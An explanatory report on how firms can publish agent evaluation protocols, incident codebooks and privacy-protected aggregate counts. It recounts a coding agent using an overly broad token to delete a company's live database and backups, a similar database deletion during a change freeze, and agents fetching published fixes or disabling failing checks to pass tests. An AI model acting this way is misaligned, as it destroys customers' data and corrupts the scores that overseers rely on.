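# Publishing evaluation protocols and incident categories for AI agents when the data must stay private

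## What can be published when the data cannot

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. For example, an agent can open the accounts, find a billing error and correct it, while a chatbot can explain how to do so. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and do research online. The companies that build or run these agents have the best evidence of how the agents perform and fail, because they can record every session. Much of that evidence must stay private because it contains customers' data, trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and test questions that lose their value once developers can train a model on them.

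A company that must keep its data private can still publish how it tests its agents, how it categorizes the incidents it records, and how the results affect its decisions. Outsiders need this information to interpret any number the company releases, and the company can provide it without disclosing any customer records.

### Why an agent's score does not belong to its model

A model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness, gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and, in many products, shortens the history when it grows too long. The transcript is the full record of one run, including prompts, model output, tool calls and tool responses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,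 distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may say at the end of a transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide adds that testing "an agent" means testing the scaffold and the model together.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and among models of similar strength. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, with one scaffold and 55.4% with another.

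In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most such comparisons lack. They tested seven models in three scaffolds on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from real bug reports in open-source projects. Swapping the scaffold changed the pass or fail outcome on 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a plain rerun, while swapping the model changed 26%. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed both others by 8 to 9 points with one model on a larger set of tasks, and led one of them by 14 points with a different model on the hard set. Liu and Han's models differ a good deal in strength, so their result does not refute Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim, but it does mean that a gap between two scaffolds deserves little trust if it was measured only once.

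The choice of test matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a measure of how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. It ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from near zero to 0.58.

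Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is picked, a larger difference than many reported improvements.

An agent's computing resources can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) held the model, the scaffold and the tasks constant and changed only those resources. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was 6 points higher in the most generous setting than in the tightest. Tight memory limits ended some runs, and generous ones let the agent install large software libraries that it could not otherwise have used. Internet access can matter even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had web access, two families of models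 fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

Finally, the same agent can get very different scores under different scoring rules. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time and at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. A reader who sees only one of these percentages cannot tell which rule produced it.

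### One deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the data and backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

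In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. The agent used an old route into Railway's system that deleted immediately, while the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the delay to the old route, and it reports that it recovered all the data.

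The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that also has an entry on the event. That entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is a software-generated summary that instead lists "significant data loss". Railway has an interest in the more favourable account, and PocketOS's customers did go without their records for a time. But someone who finds only the summary will not learn that the data was recovered.

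Outsiders can learn from this incident that such a failure is possible and that wide permissions with no undo make it worse. Railway learned enough to change its product. But nobody can tell from the incident alone how often agents do this, how much a narrower token would reduce the rate, or whether a rival agent is safer. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Even with both reports, readers cannot rank the two products, because they do not know how many sessions each one ran or how many deletions went unreported.

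Collecting hundreds of incident accounts leaves the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 487 records drawn from public disclosures, so its counts depend on who publishes. It also lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in every record, although such access is what allowed an agent at PocketOS to delete a database after a bad guess.

### From a story to a rate

Turning accounts of incidents into a rate requires both the number of events and a denominator, the number of runs, sessions or users among which they occurred. For self-driving cars, the denominator can be distance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of miles driven autonomously. For most agents, only the firms that run them can count the sessions. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that the lack of a denominator could undermine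 incident-reporting laws in the EU and US states.

The numerator is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what the counters treat as one event. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that later articles can turn a single incident into several entries.

Suppose a firm sells a coding agent to other companies and handles 200,000 sessions a month. Its contracts forbid it to release customers' code or transcripts. In one month, its staff find 10 sessions in which the agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete. Dividing 10 by 200,000 gives a rate of 5 such sessions per 100,000. The firm and all figures about it, here and later, are invented.

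One month is only a sample of how the agent behaves, so the same agent might make 7 or 14 deletions the next month. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. Analysts usually use a 95% interval, built by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. For 10 deletions in 200,000 sessions, the interval is roughly 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000, so a count of 14 the next month would be weak evidence that the agent had become worse. Test scores need intervals too. The 14-point lead that Liu and Han measured on 45 tasks had a 90% interval of 7 to 23 points. An interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for deletions that the staff missed or test tasks that don't resemble customers' work.

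Comparing the safety of agents also requires the number of sessions. A competitor with the same failure rate and a tenth of the sessions would see about one deletion a month, so anyone who only counted reported deletions would call its agent ten times safer.

### What the firm can release and what it holds back

The firm could publish "5 per 100,000 sessions" without breaking a contract. But a customer would learn very little from the figure without knowing how the staff looked for deletions, whether a file that the user restored a minute later counts, and what happens if the rate doubles. These answers belong in separate documents.

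An **evaluation protocol** is the written procedure for a test, including the tasks, environment, scaffold, budget, number of runs, scoring and analysis. The firm can state that its agent works without internet access, that each task gets five attempts, and that a run fails if the agent changes anything outside the project folder. It can also state memory limits, and Anthropic's engineers recommend giving both the amount guaranteed to each task and the point at which the system kills the run. These details don't expose any customer, and an outsider can use the protocol to repeat the procedure on another agent with other tasks of the same kind. The outsider still cannot confirm that the firm followed its procedure or that its private tasks were any good.

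**Incident categories** are the headings under which a firm files what went wrong in real use. An incident is an event in which an agent's action or failure caused harm or broke a limit set for it, though each scheme defines incidents differently. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Categories are of little use to outsiders without a codebook, the written rules by which people assign events to them. In the PocketOS case, a codebook is needed to decide whether a database that comes back after a day or so counts as "data loss". Without one, Railway and the OECD's software can describe the same event in opposite terms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, publishes the questions that its annotators answer about each incident next to the resulting counts, so a reader can see what a label such as "differential treatment"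 covers.

**Governance rules** connect the numbers to decisions. The invented firm might commit to withdrawing a version of its agent if unrequested deletions pass 10 per 100,000 sessions, and name the person who decides. Such a rule contains no private data, and it gives outsiders a commitment to hold the firm to, which a test score alone does not.

Firms usually withhold user logs and transcripts, system prompts, and test items. Logs and transcripts contain customers' code, names and sometimes passwords. System prompts, the standing instructions that a firm writes into its scaffold, are trade secrets and can show an attacker where the limits are. Test items stop measuring anything once developers have trained on them. Even when firms withhold all of this, a very detailed protocol can give away the test, and a very small count can point to a customer.

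### What evaluations measure now

Published evaluations of agents cover a narrow part of what a buyer or regulator would want to know. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. They recorded which kinds of measure each paper used:

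| Kind of measure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical, such as accuracy or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance, such as robustness or compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred, such as trust or ease of use | 30% |
| Economic, such as cost savings | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any measurement over a longer period | 5% |

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues published their codebook, and its counting rules make the figures look generous. One "yes" on a checklist was enough for a paper to count under a heading, and ratings from a simulated user could count as human-centred. The review also reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers but only 83% overall, which is impossible if the overall figure combines the two groups. The percentages probably rest on different sets of papers. The team warns that its sample may not represent industry, where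 evaluation methods are often proprietary. The review is good evidence that public evaluations rarely follow agents over time or study the people who use them, but it does not show whether companies measure these things in private. It shows that the published tests do little to support companies' claims about productivity, but it does not show that those claims are false.

Experts at a workshop held by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, reached a similar diagnosis in October 2025. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion among the more than 40 participants, who came from government, universities, industry and civil society. They found no agreed definition of an agent, and the summary recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do. It also recommends standardized,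 transparent and reproducible evaluation methods, trials in realistic settings, and continued monitoring after release. According to the summary, a single accuracy score is not enough because agents behave differently from run to run, and evaluators should report cost alongside performance.

Those requests conflict. A test is easiest to reproduce when its tasks are fixed and public, while a trial with real customers produces records that the firm has promised to keep private. Tabassi and colleagues want audit trails that capture the actions an agent took, the alternatives it considered and its reasons. They leave open what firms should log, in how much detail, and how to present it to an auditor. Even if the invented firm kept such a trail for all 200,000 of its monthly sessions, its contracts would forbid it to publish any of them.

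## Deciding what to publish, summarise or hold back

A contract that bars a firm from publishing a customer's transcripts may still allow it to publish how many there are, which fields its logs contain and how its staff read the transcripts. The firm can decide item by item what to release, since it would withhold more than it needs to if it treated all of this as confidential. For each item, staff ask why the firm would withhold it, whom its release would harm, and what an outsider could not work out without it. They then publish the item or a substitute that keeps most of what the outsider needs. If they can offer neither, they publish the reason.

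### Why a firm withholds an item

There are five common reasons, and they differ in who can lift the restriction and when:

- **Personal data** stays private unless the person consents or the firm removes whatever identifies them.
- **A contract** binds the firm only until the customer agrees to a release, so the firm can ask.
- **A trade secret** belongs to the firm, which can give it up whenever it likes.
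- **Security details** become less dangerous once engineers have fixed the flaw. Railway's public account of the PocketOS deletion, for example, came after its fix.
- **Test tasks** need protection only until the firm retires the test.

Practitioners describe several of the same obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-4, which draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. Logs can contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Workshop participants added that "much relevant information is proprietary" and that firms have few incentives to report incidents. The participants are anonymous, and Rao and colleagues don't estimate how often each obstacle stops a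 release, so the report is good evidence that these obstacles are real but not that they explain most of what firms withhold.

Asking who would suffer forces staff to name a person or an organisation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists four harms that the company tries to prevent when it shares data with outside researchers. An intruder might link a person to something they discussed with Claude, learn a sensitive fact about a person, learn a sensitive fact about a small group, or link an organisation to an activity that it has not made public. Anthropic also excludes some things from its definition of privacy harm, including findings that it would prefer not to be true. A firm that sells agents needs the same exclusion so that its staff do not come to count bad publicity as a harm.

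How much the reader loses when a detail is withheld varies just as much. An outsider can't interpret a test score without the number of attempts and the memory limit, and publishing those two figures harms nobody. Leaving out the names of a customer's files takes almost nothing away from the outsider.

### What each substitute keeps and loses

A redacted transcript keeps the order of events, so a reader can see what the agent had read before it deleted a file and whether anyone approved the deletion. But removing names may not protect the customer. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity, of the kind found in incident reports, could help outsiders identify users. A transcript of the PocketOS deletion with no names would still show a car rental database being deleted in nine seconds, and anyone who had read the news could recognise the incident.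 Cutting the times, the commands and the type of business would protect the customer better, but it would also remove most of what made the transcript informative.

An invented example can keep the structure of a real case without revealing its contents. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses such examples to define six decisions that an agent can face: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. It illustrates "ask" with a user who wants to reschedule "the meeting" when two meetings match, so the reader learns what the label means without seeing anybody's calendar. Claude Opus 4.7 generated all 1,342 test items and their correct answers. The researchers had no human-checked sample, and they warn that generated items may oversimplify real work. Invented items can show how a test works, but not how often an agent fails at customers' tasks.

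Public data can also stand in for private data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and explains its categories of user expertise with paraphrased sessions, many of them from a public dataset. The paraphrases make the categories clear, but they are not evidence that the private sessions look similar. Anthropic saw how public and private data can differ in a pilot where three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Nobody could read the private conversations, so the errors were hard to catch.

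Publishing a representative subset of real items lets outsiders judge their quality. The firm has to draw the subset at random and publish the method, or readers will suspect that the firm picked flattering cases. A small subset gives imprecise results. For example, an agent that passes 70% of 50 randomly chosen tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 percentage points either way. The firm should no longer use the published tasks for scoring.

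The most cautious option is to describe the schema, which lists each record's fields and their possible values. Mazaheri and Mazaheri plan to release their definitions, prompts, schemas, scripts and results, subject to safety, licensing and anonymity review. If they can't release everything, they will publish a representative subset or redacted examples of the schema.

Their own results show how much a schema can matter. Given a list of possible failures, the eight models they tested named the exact step where a run went wrong only 9% to 15% of the time, but came within one step 77% to 94% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models and the answer key number the steps differently. The key marks the decision that caused the error, while some models may mark the later observation that revealed it. A reader who had only the exact-step score would conclude that the models can't find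 errors. With the schema, which defines a step and where the numbering starts, the reader could see that a numbering mismatch may explain the low score, but still couldn't check whether the answer key is right.

### How developers have published aggregate data

Aggregate counts describe many sessions without showing any of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents request, from software that the company's customers had built on Claude. Claude read each call in context and rated its risk and autonomy. The system grouped similar actions and dropped any group with too few calls or customers. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They reported that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 0.8%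 of actions appeared irreversible.

No laboratory test could have produced those figures, but the protections made them harder to interpret. The researchers could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real, and they believe that many apparent data thefts were security tests. The minimum group size also hid any task that only a few customers performed. That loss is small in a study of common uses but serious in incident reporting, because other customers may need to know about a new failure that has affected only two.

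OpenAI's researchers also used automated classifiers to study the company's Codex agent without reading users' messages (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). They worked from samples. To estimate how long tasks would take a person, they used only 0.1% of individual accounts, all of which had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They published the classifiers' instructions, so outsiders can apply the same categories elsewhere. They reported growth by type of user as an index, with August 2025 set to 1. The index shows how fast use is growing without revealing the number of users, so readers can't use it as a denominator for calculating rates.

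When Anthropic shared results with the outside groups, it also excluded business customers and had staff read every group description before release. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in the group's description. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes in response. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used synthetic medical chats on a local copy of the system to show that one person's data can still leak despite redaction, grouping and minimum group sizes.

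### How totals reveal what a firm left out

Readers can sometimes recover a withheld count by subtraction. If a company publishes a total of 41 incidents and, elsewhere, a total of 38 for all sectors except healthcare, readers can work out that healthcare had 3. If the company's only healthcare customer is a hospital, anyone who knows that can tell how many incidents the hospital had.

Percentages leak information in the same way. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The system suppresses the last category because it is too small, but readers can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

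The usual defence is small-cell suppression, or leaving out every count below a minimum, such as 5. Suppose the 41 incidents comprise 17 in finance, 12 in retail, 9 in logistics and 3 in healthcare. If the company hides only the healthcare figure, readers can find it by subtracting the other three from the total. The company has to hide a second figure, perhaps the one for logistics, so that readers can work out only that the two sectors had 12 incidents between them. It could instead merge the two sectors into a single row, which is simpler and gives readers nearly the same information.

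Each row needs a minimum number of customers as well as a minimum number of incidents, because all the incidents in a row could have come from one customer. The company also has to compare each new report with the old ones, because readers could subtract a count for February to June from a count for January to June to get the count for January.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppression protects only against the calculations that somebody thought to check. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows. To provide it, a firm adds random noise to a count before publishing it. Let M be the procedure that produces the published figure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one lacks a single customer's records. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

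P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including a customer's records can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without them. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser version, which adds a small allowance δ (delta) to the maximum probability.

The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to meet this condition for a count. It draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one customer can change the count. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2. With ε = 1 and at most one incident per customer, the standard deviation is about 1.4. With up to five incidents per customer, it is about 7.1. The published figure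 would fall in these ranges 95% of the time:

| True count | At most one incident per customer | Up to five incidents per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −12 to 18 |
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 385 to 415 |

A count of 400 remains useful in both cases, but the larger noise would make a count of 3 too unreliable to use, because the published figure would be negative more than a quarter of the time.

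The firm has to choose whether to protect each incident or each customer. Chen and colleagues define the guarantee for a single record. If a firm adds only enough noise to protect one incident, the factor of 2.7 becomes e^5, or about 148, for a customer who has had five. Protecting customers with up to five incidents requires more noise and a cap of five counted incidents per customer. The cap makes the total too low if any customer had more than five.

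Protection also weakens with each release. Twelve monthly counts with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 12 for a customer who stays all year. To keep the yearly total at 1, a firm would need ε = 1/12 each month, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 17 even if each customer contributed at most one incident a month. The invented firm from the previous section finds about 10 unrequested deletions a month, so the noise would be too large for its count to be useful. It would do better to publish the exact total across all customers and merge its small sectors. Noise suits firms with larger counts or many overlapping tables.

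Text is harder to protect than numbers. The developers of Anthropic's tool wrote that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to its rich descriptions. *Urania* (2025) presents a method that provides such a guarantee for summaries of chatbot use by choosing keywords and grouping conversations with differential privacy. Rare categories are still likely to disappear. In Chen and colleagues' method, a category that a model finds in the data appears only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With a noise standard deviation of 5 and a δ of one in 100,000, the threshold is about 22 records.

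Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by having a model propose further categories from general knowledge. A firm can similarly write its incident categories before it looks at the data. A heading such as "deleted a backup" then reveals nothing about any customer, even if the firm has to withhold the count beneath it.

### When "proprietary" is a pretext

A firm that decides what to withhold can use a legitimate reason for secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. A participant in the NIST workshops said that some parties have an incentive to conceal information that would be useful to society but unfavourable to them. Sorting items one by one doesn't remove that incentive, because the firm's own staff do the sorting.

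When a firm commits to a reason for each omission, outsiders can challenge that reason. If it writes only "proprietary", they have little to argue with. If it writes "We withhold the sector counts because our contracts forbid us to identify customers", a customer can reply that its contract allows merged counts, and a statistician can propose groups large enough that no customer can be identified. The firm should give its reasons before it knows the results. If it published its deletion rate when the rate was 2 per 100,000 but called it a trade secret when it was 9, few readers would believe that reason.

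Anthropic's pilot is a partial precedent. Its agreements with the research groups allowed it to review their work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It told the groups why it had altered or removed each category, and it published the percentage affected. In the study of Claude Code by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic altered or removed 1.8% of the categories, which covered 2.96% of the conversations. The percentage for the Oxford group's study excludes an entire question, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote. Anthropic removed that question's results because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

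"Confidential information" is still a broad ground for withholding material, and Anthropic made the final decision about what to share. Publishing a reason lets others dispute an omission but does not prove that the reason is true. When a dispute depends on what the withheld item contains, someone outside the firm has to examine the item and attest to the facts.

### A sorting table for the invented firm

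The invented firm could sort its material like this:

| Item | Reason to withhold it | Who would suffer from release | What readers lose without it | What the firm publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test procedure, including attempts, limits and scoring | None | Nobody | Any means of interpreting the score | All of it |
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them | Anyone relying on later scores | A check on the tasks' quality | The schema and five invented tasks now; the real tasks when the test retires |
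| Customers' transcripts | Personal data and contracts | Customers and their staff | The order of events in a failure | Counts, plus a redacted account if the customer agrees |
| System prompt | Trade secret and security | The firm, and customers if an attacker exploits it | The instructions behind the agent's behaviour | A plain summary of the agent's limits |
| Monthly deletions and sessions | Trade secret | The firm, if rivals learn its volume | The failure rate | Both figures: 10 deletions in 200,000 sessions |
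| Deletions by sector | Contracts | Customers in small sectors | Differences in risk between industries | Yearly counts, with small sectors merged |
| Details of an unfixed security flaw | Security | Customers | A full explanation of the risk | The type of flaw now; the details after the fix |
| Incident codebook | None | Nobody | The meaning of every count | All of it |
| Rule for withdrawing a version | None | Nobody | A commitment to hold the firm to | All of it |

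## Writing an evaluation protocol that outsiders can follow

The invented firm has decided to publish its whole test procedure and keep the test tasks private. Its staff must now describe the procedure in enough detail for an engineer elsewhere to build a comparable test. The staff take for granted much of what that engineer needs to know, such as which version of the model they ran or what they did when a run crashed.

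### The main guides

NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software can score, and applies to agents as well as models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement, divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The centre that wrote the draft, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

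Nine countries and the European Union issued *Best Practice* in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For agents' reliability, scaffolds and test environments, it refers readers to other works, including the NIST draft and METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*.

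*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact list of what a reader needs. It sets a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its items apply equally well to tests of a coding agent. For each item, it gives a minimum, a fuller requirement and a sample answer.

### The claim and the tasks

A protocol should open with the claim that the test is meant to support. Otherwise, a firm can measure one ability and advertise a different one. For example, a customer can't tell from a coding agent's bug-fixing score whether the agent deletes files along the way. The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before running any tests, and to list what they have left out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds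 that evaluators should state the kind of use they have in mind, because a result for a typical user may not hold for an attacker who rephrases a request hundreds of times. ISED also says evaluators should disclose any ties to the developer. A firm can publish all of this while keeping its test tasks private.

The claim should also state in advance what each result would mean. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a hypothetical developer commits beforehand to a threshold of 60%, the score of science undergraduates on the same test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, since the multiple-choice test is much easier than laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has them. Safety tests of agents are similarly lopsided. If an agent deletes the wrong files in a small, tidy test project, the firm has a problem, but a clean record there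 is weak evidence that the agent is safe in customers' larger, messier systems.

The protocol should state how many tasks there are, where they came from, when staff wrote them and how staff chose them. If the firm used only part of a longer test, McCaslin and colleagues require it to state the size of the part, the size of the full test and how it selected the part. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or an easier selection of tasks.

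Private tasks need more description than public ones because readers can't inspect them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which included no sample question from a private set of 33 about biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether the set tested recall of facts or planning. STREAM calls for at least one sample item and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and a statement of how typical the item is. Publishing one item does little to help developers train on the test. ISED suggests that evaluators who can't release a dataset describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add synthetic examples. The firm's schema and five invented tasks would serve this purpose if the firm also stated how hard the invented tasks are compared with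 the real ones.

### The agent and what it can reach

The environment is everything the agent can see and change during a run. If the protocol describes it vaguely, evaluators will disagree about what counts as cheating. Liu and Han discarded their runs with web access because agents were fetching published fixes, but another team might have counted the same runs as successes. The International Network also warns of agents that disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the environment. NIST recommends that evaluators close such loopholes, put clear rules in the task prompt, and review transcripts for cheating. The firm can publish in full its rules, its list of tools, and its policy on internet access.

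Permissions matter most for a test of unrequested deletions. If the agent can reach only one folder during the test, readers can't learn what it would do with an access token like the one at PocketOS. The firm should therefore list the permissions in the test next to those that its customers usually grant. Describing typical permissions doesn't expose any one customer's system.

The protocol also has to identify the exact model version and state whether customers get the same one, since a firm might test a preliminary version and sell another. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active. It's hard to predict whether safeguards will raise or lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues note that one OpenAI model did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them. The company that hosts the model can also affect results. Some hosts limit how much text a model can take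 in at once, or store its parameters at lower precision to save computing power, so the International Network advises evaluators to record the provider.

If the scaffold is open source, its name and version may be enough. For a proprietary scaffold, an outsider needs to know which tools it offers, when it shortens the history, whether it retries failed steps and whether a person approves risky actions. The firm's summary of its system prompt won't let anyone reproduce the test exactly, but it should at least show whether the prompt warns the agent against deleting files, because that warning changes the test.

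### The effort behind a score

Evaluators can usually raise a score by rewriting prompts, adding tools or allowing more attempts, which researchers call elicitation. A firm that wants to sell an agent has a reason to do much more of it on its own product than on a competitor's. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has a reason to do little, because weak elicitation makes the model look safer. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with a better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five attempts.

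An evaluator comparing two agents must also choose whether to give both the same prompt or look for the best prompt for each. The International Network accepts either approach, depending on what the evaluator wants to learn, but requires the same scoring rules for every agent. Readers need to know which approach the evaluator took, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

Elicitation can also inflate a score if staff adjust the agent on the same tasks they use to grade it. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Staff explore two to five tasks by hand, tune the agent on 70–80% of the full set, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small tests. With 50 tasks, the final set would contain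 only 10 to 15, and each task would move the score by 7 to 10 percentage points. A firm with few tasks would do better to keep more of them for the final score and tune on public ones.

The firm can publish the hours it spent on elicitation, the number of configurations it tried and the effect of each change, even if it keeps the prompts secret. Reed and colleagues examined three developers' reports and found that none described elicitation in full. They suspect that some details could help attackers or have commercial value, and suggest that developers show these details to an independent party who can attest that the work followed good practice.

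### Limits and repeated runs

An agent that can work for six hours may solve tasks that it can't solve in one. The protocol should state the maximum time, the memory, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Higher reasoning settings usually improve results and cost more. Limits in a test may also differ from those in the product. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the model gets 120 seconds per response in the test but 30 seconds in normal use, so customers should not expect the tested performance. The firm also has to decide whether to count a run that hits the limit as a failure. It can publish all these figures without revealing anything about the tasks.

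The number of runs is harder to settle because every repetition costs money. The NIST draft treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement for any protocol, because they measure a property of the agent that a single run can't.

Suppose two agents each take a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always passes the same 70 and fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of passing any task on each run. After a single run, both score about 70%. After five runs, Agent A has passed 70 tasks all five times, but Agent B has done so on only about 17, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A customer who knows which tasks Agent A fails can give those to a person, but this doesn't work for Agent B, because it could fail any task.

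The Princeton group ran each task five times and tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The group used few benchmarks and calls its findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently. A buyer would still need repeated runs to find out whether reliability has since caught up with accuracy.

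Repeating identical instructions still misses failures caused by rewording. In the Princeton study, agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but could fail when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A protocol can require some runs with reworded instructions and state how many, without publishing the instructions themselves.

### Scoring and graders

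A small change in the answer format can hide a real difference between models. Reed and colleagues found an example in OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. OpenAI asked models to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. After the report came out, SecureBio, which designed the test, published a recommendation to ask for every correct answer, which is much harder. Under that rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. But a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

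The scoring rule for an agent has to cover side effects as well as the result. A coding agent can fix the bug and delete a backup in the same run. The firm should state whether such a run passes, and how it combines the five attempts into one score. It can describe what its automatic checks detect without releasing the checks themselves.

Some judgements need a grader, such as whether a user's instruction covered a deletion. If people do the grading, STREAM asks for their number and qualifications, how the developer recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model does it, the developer should name the model, describe its instructions, and report how well its grades match those of human experts. STREAM cites evidence that some model graders favour answers from their own family of models. The International Network also wants evaluators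 to check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The firm can publish its grading instructions after removing any passages from private tasks.

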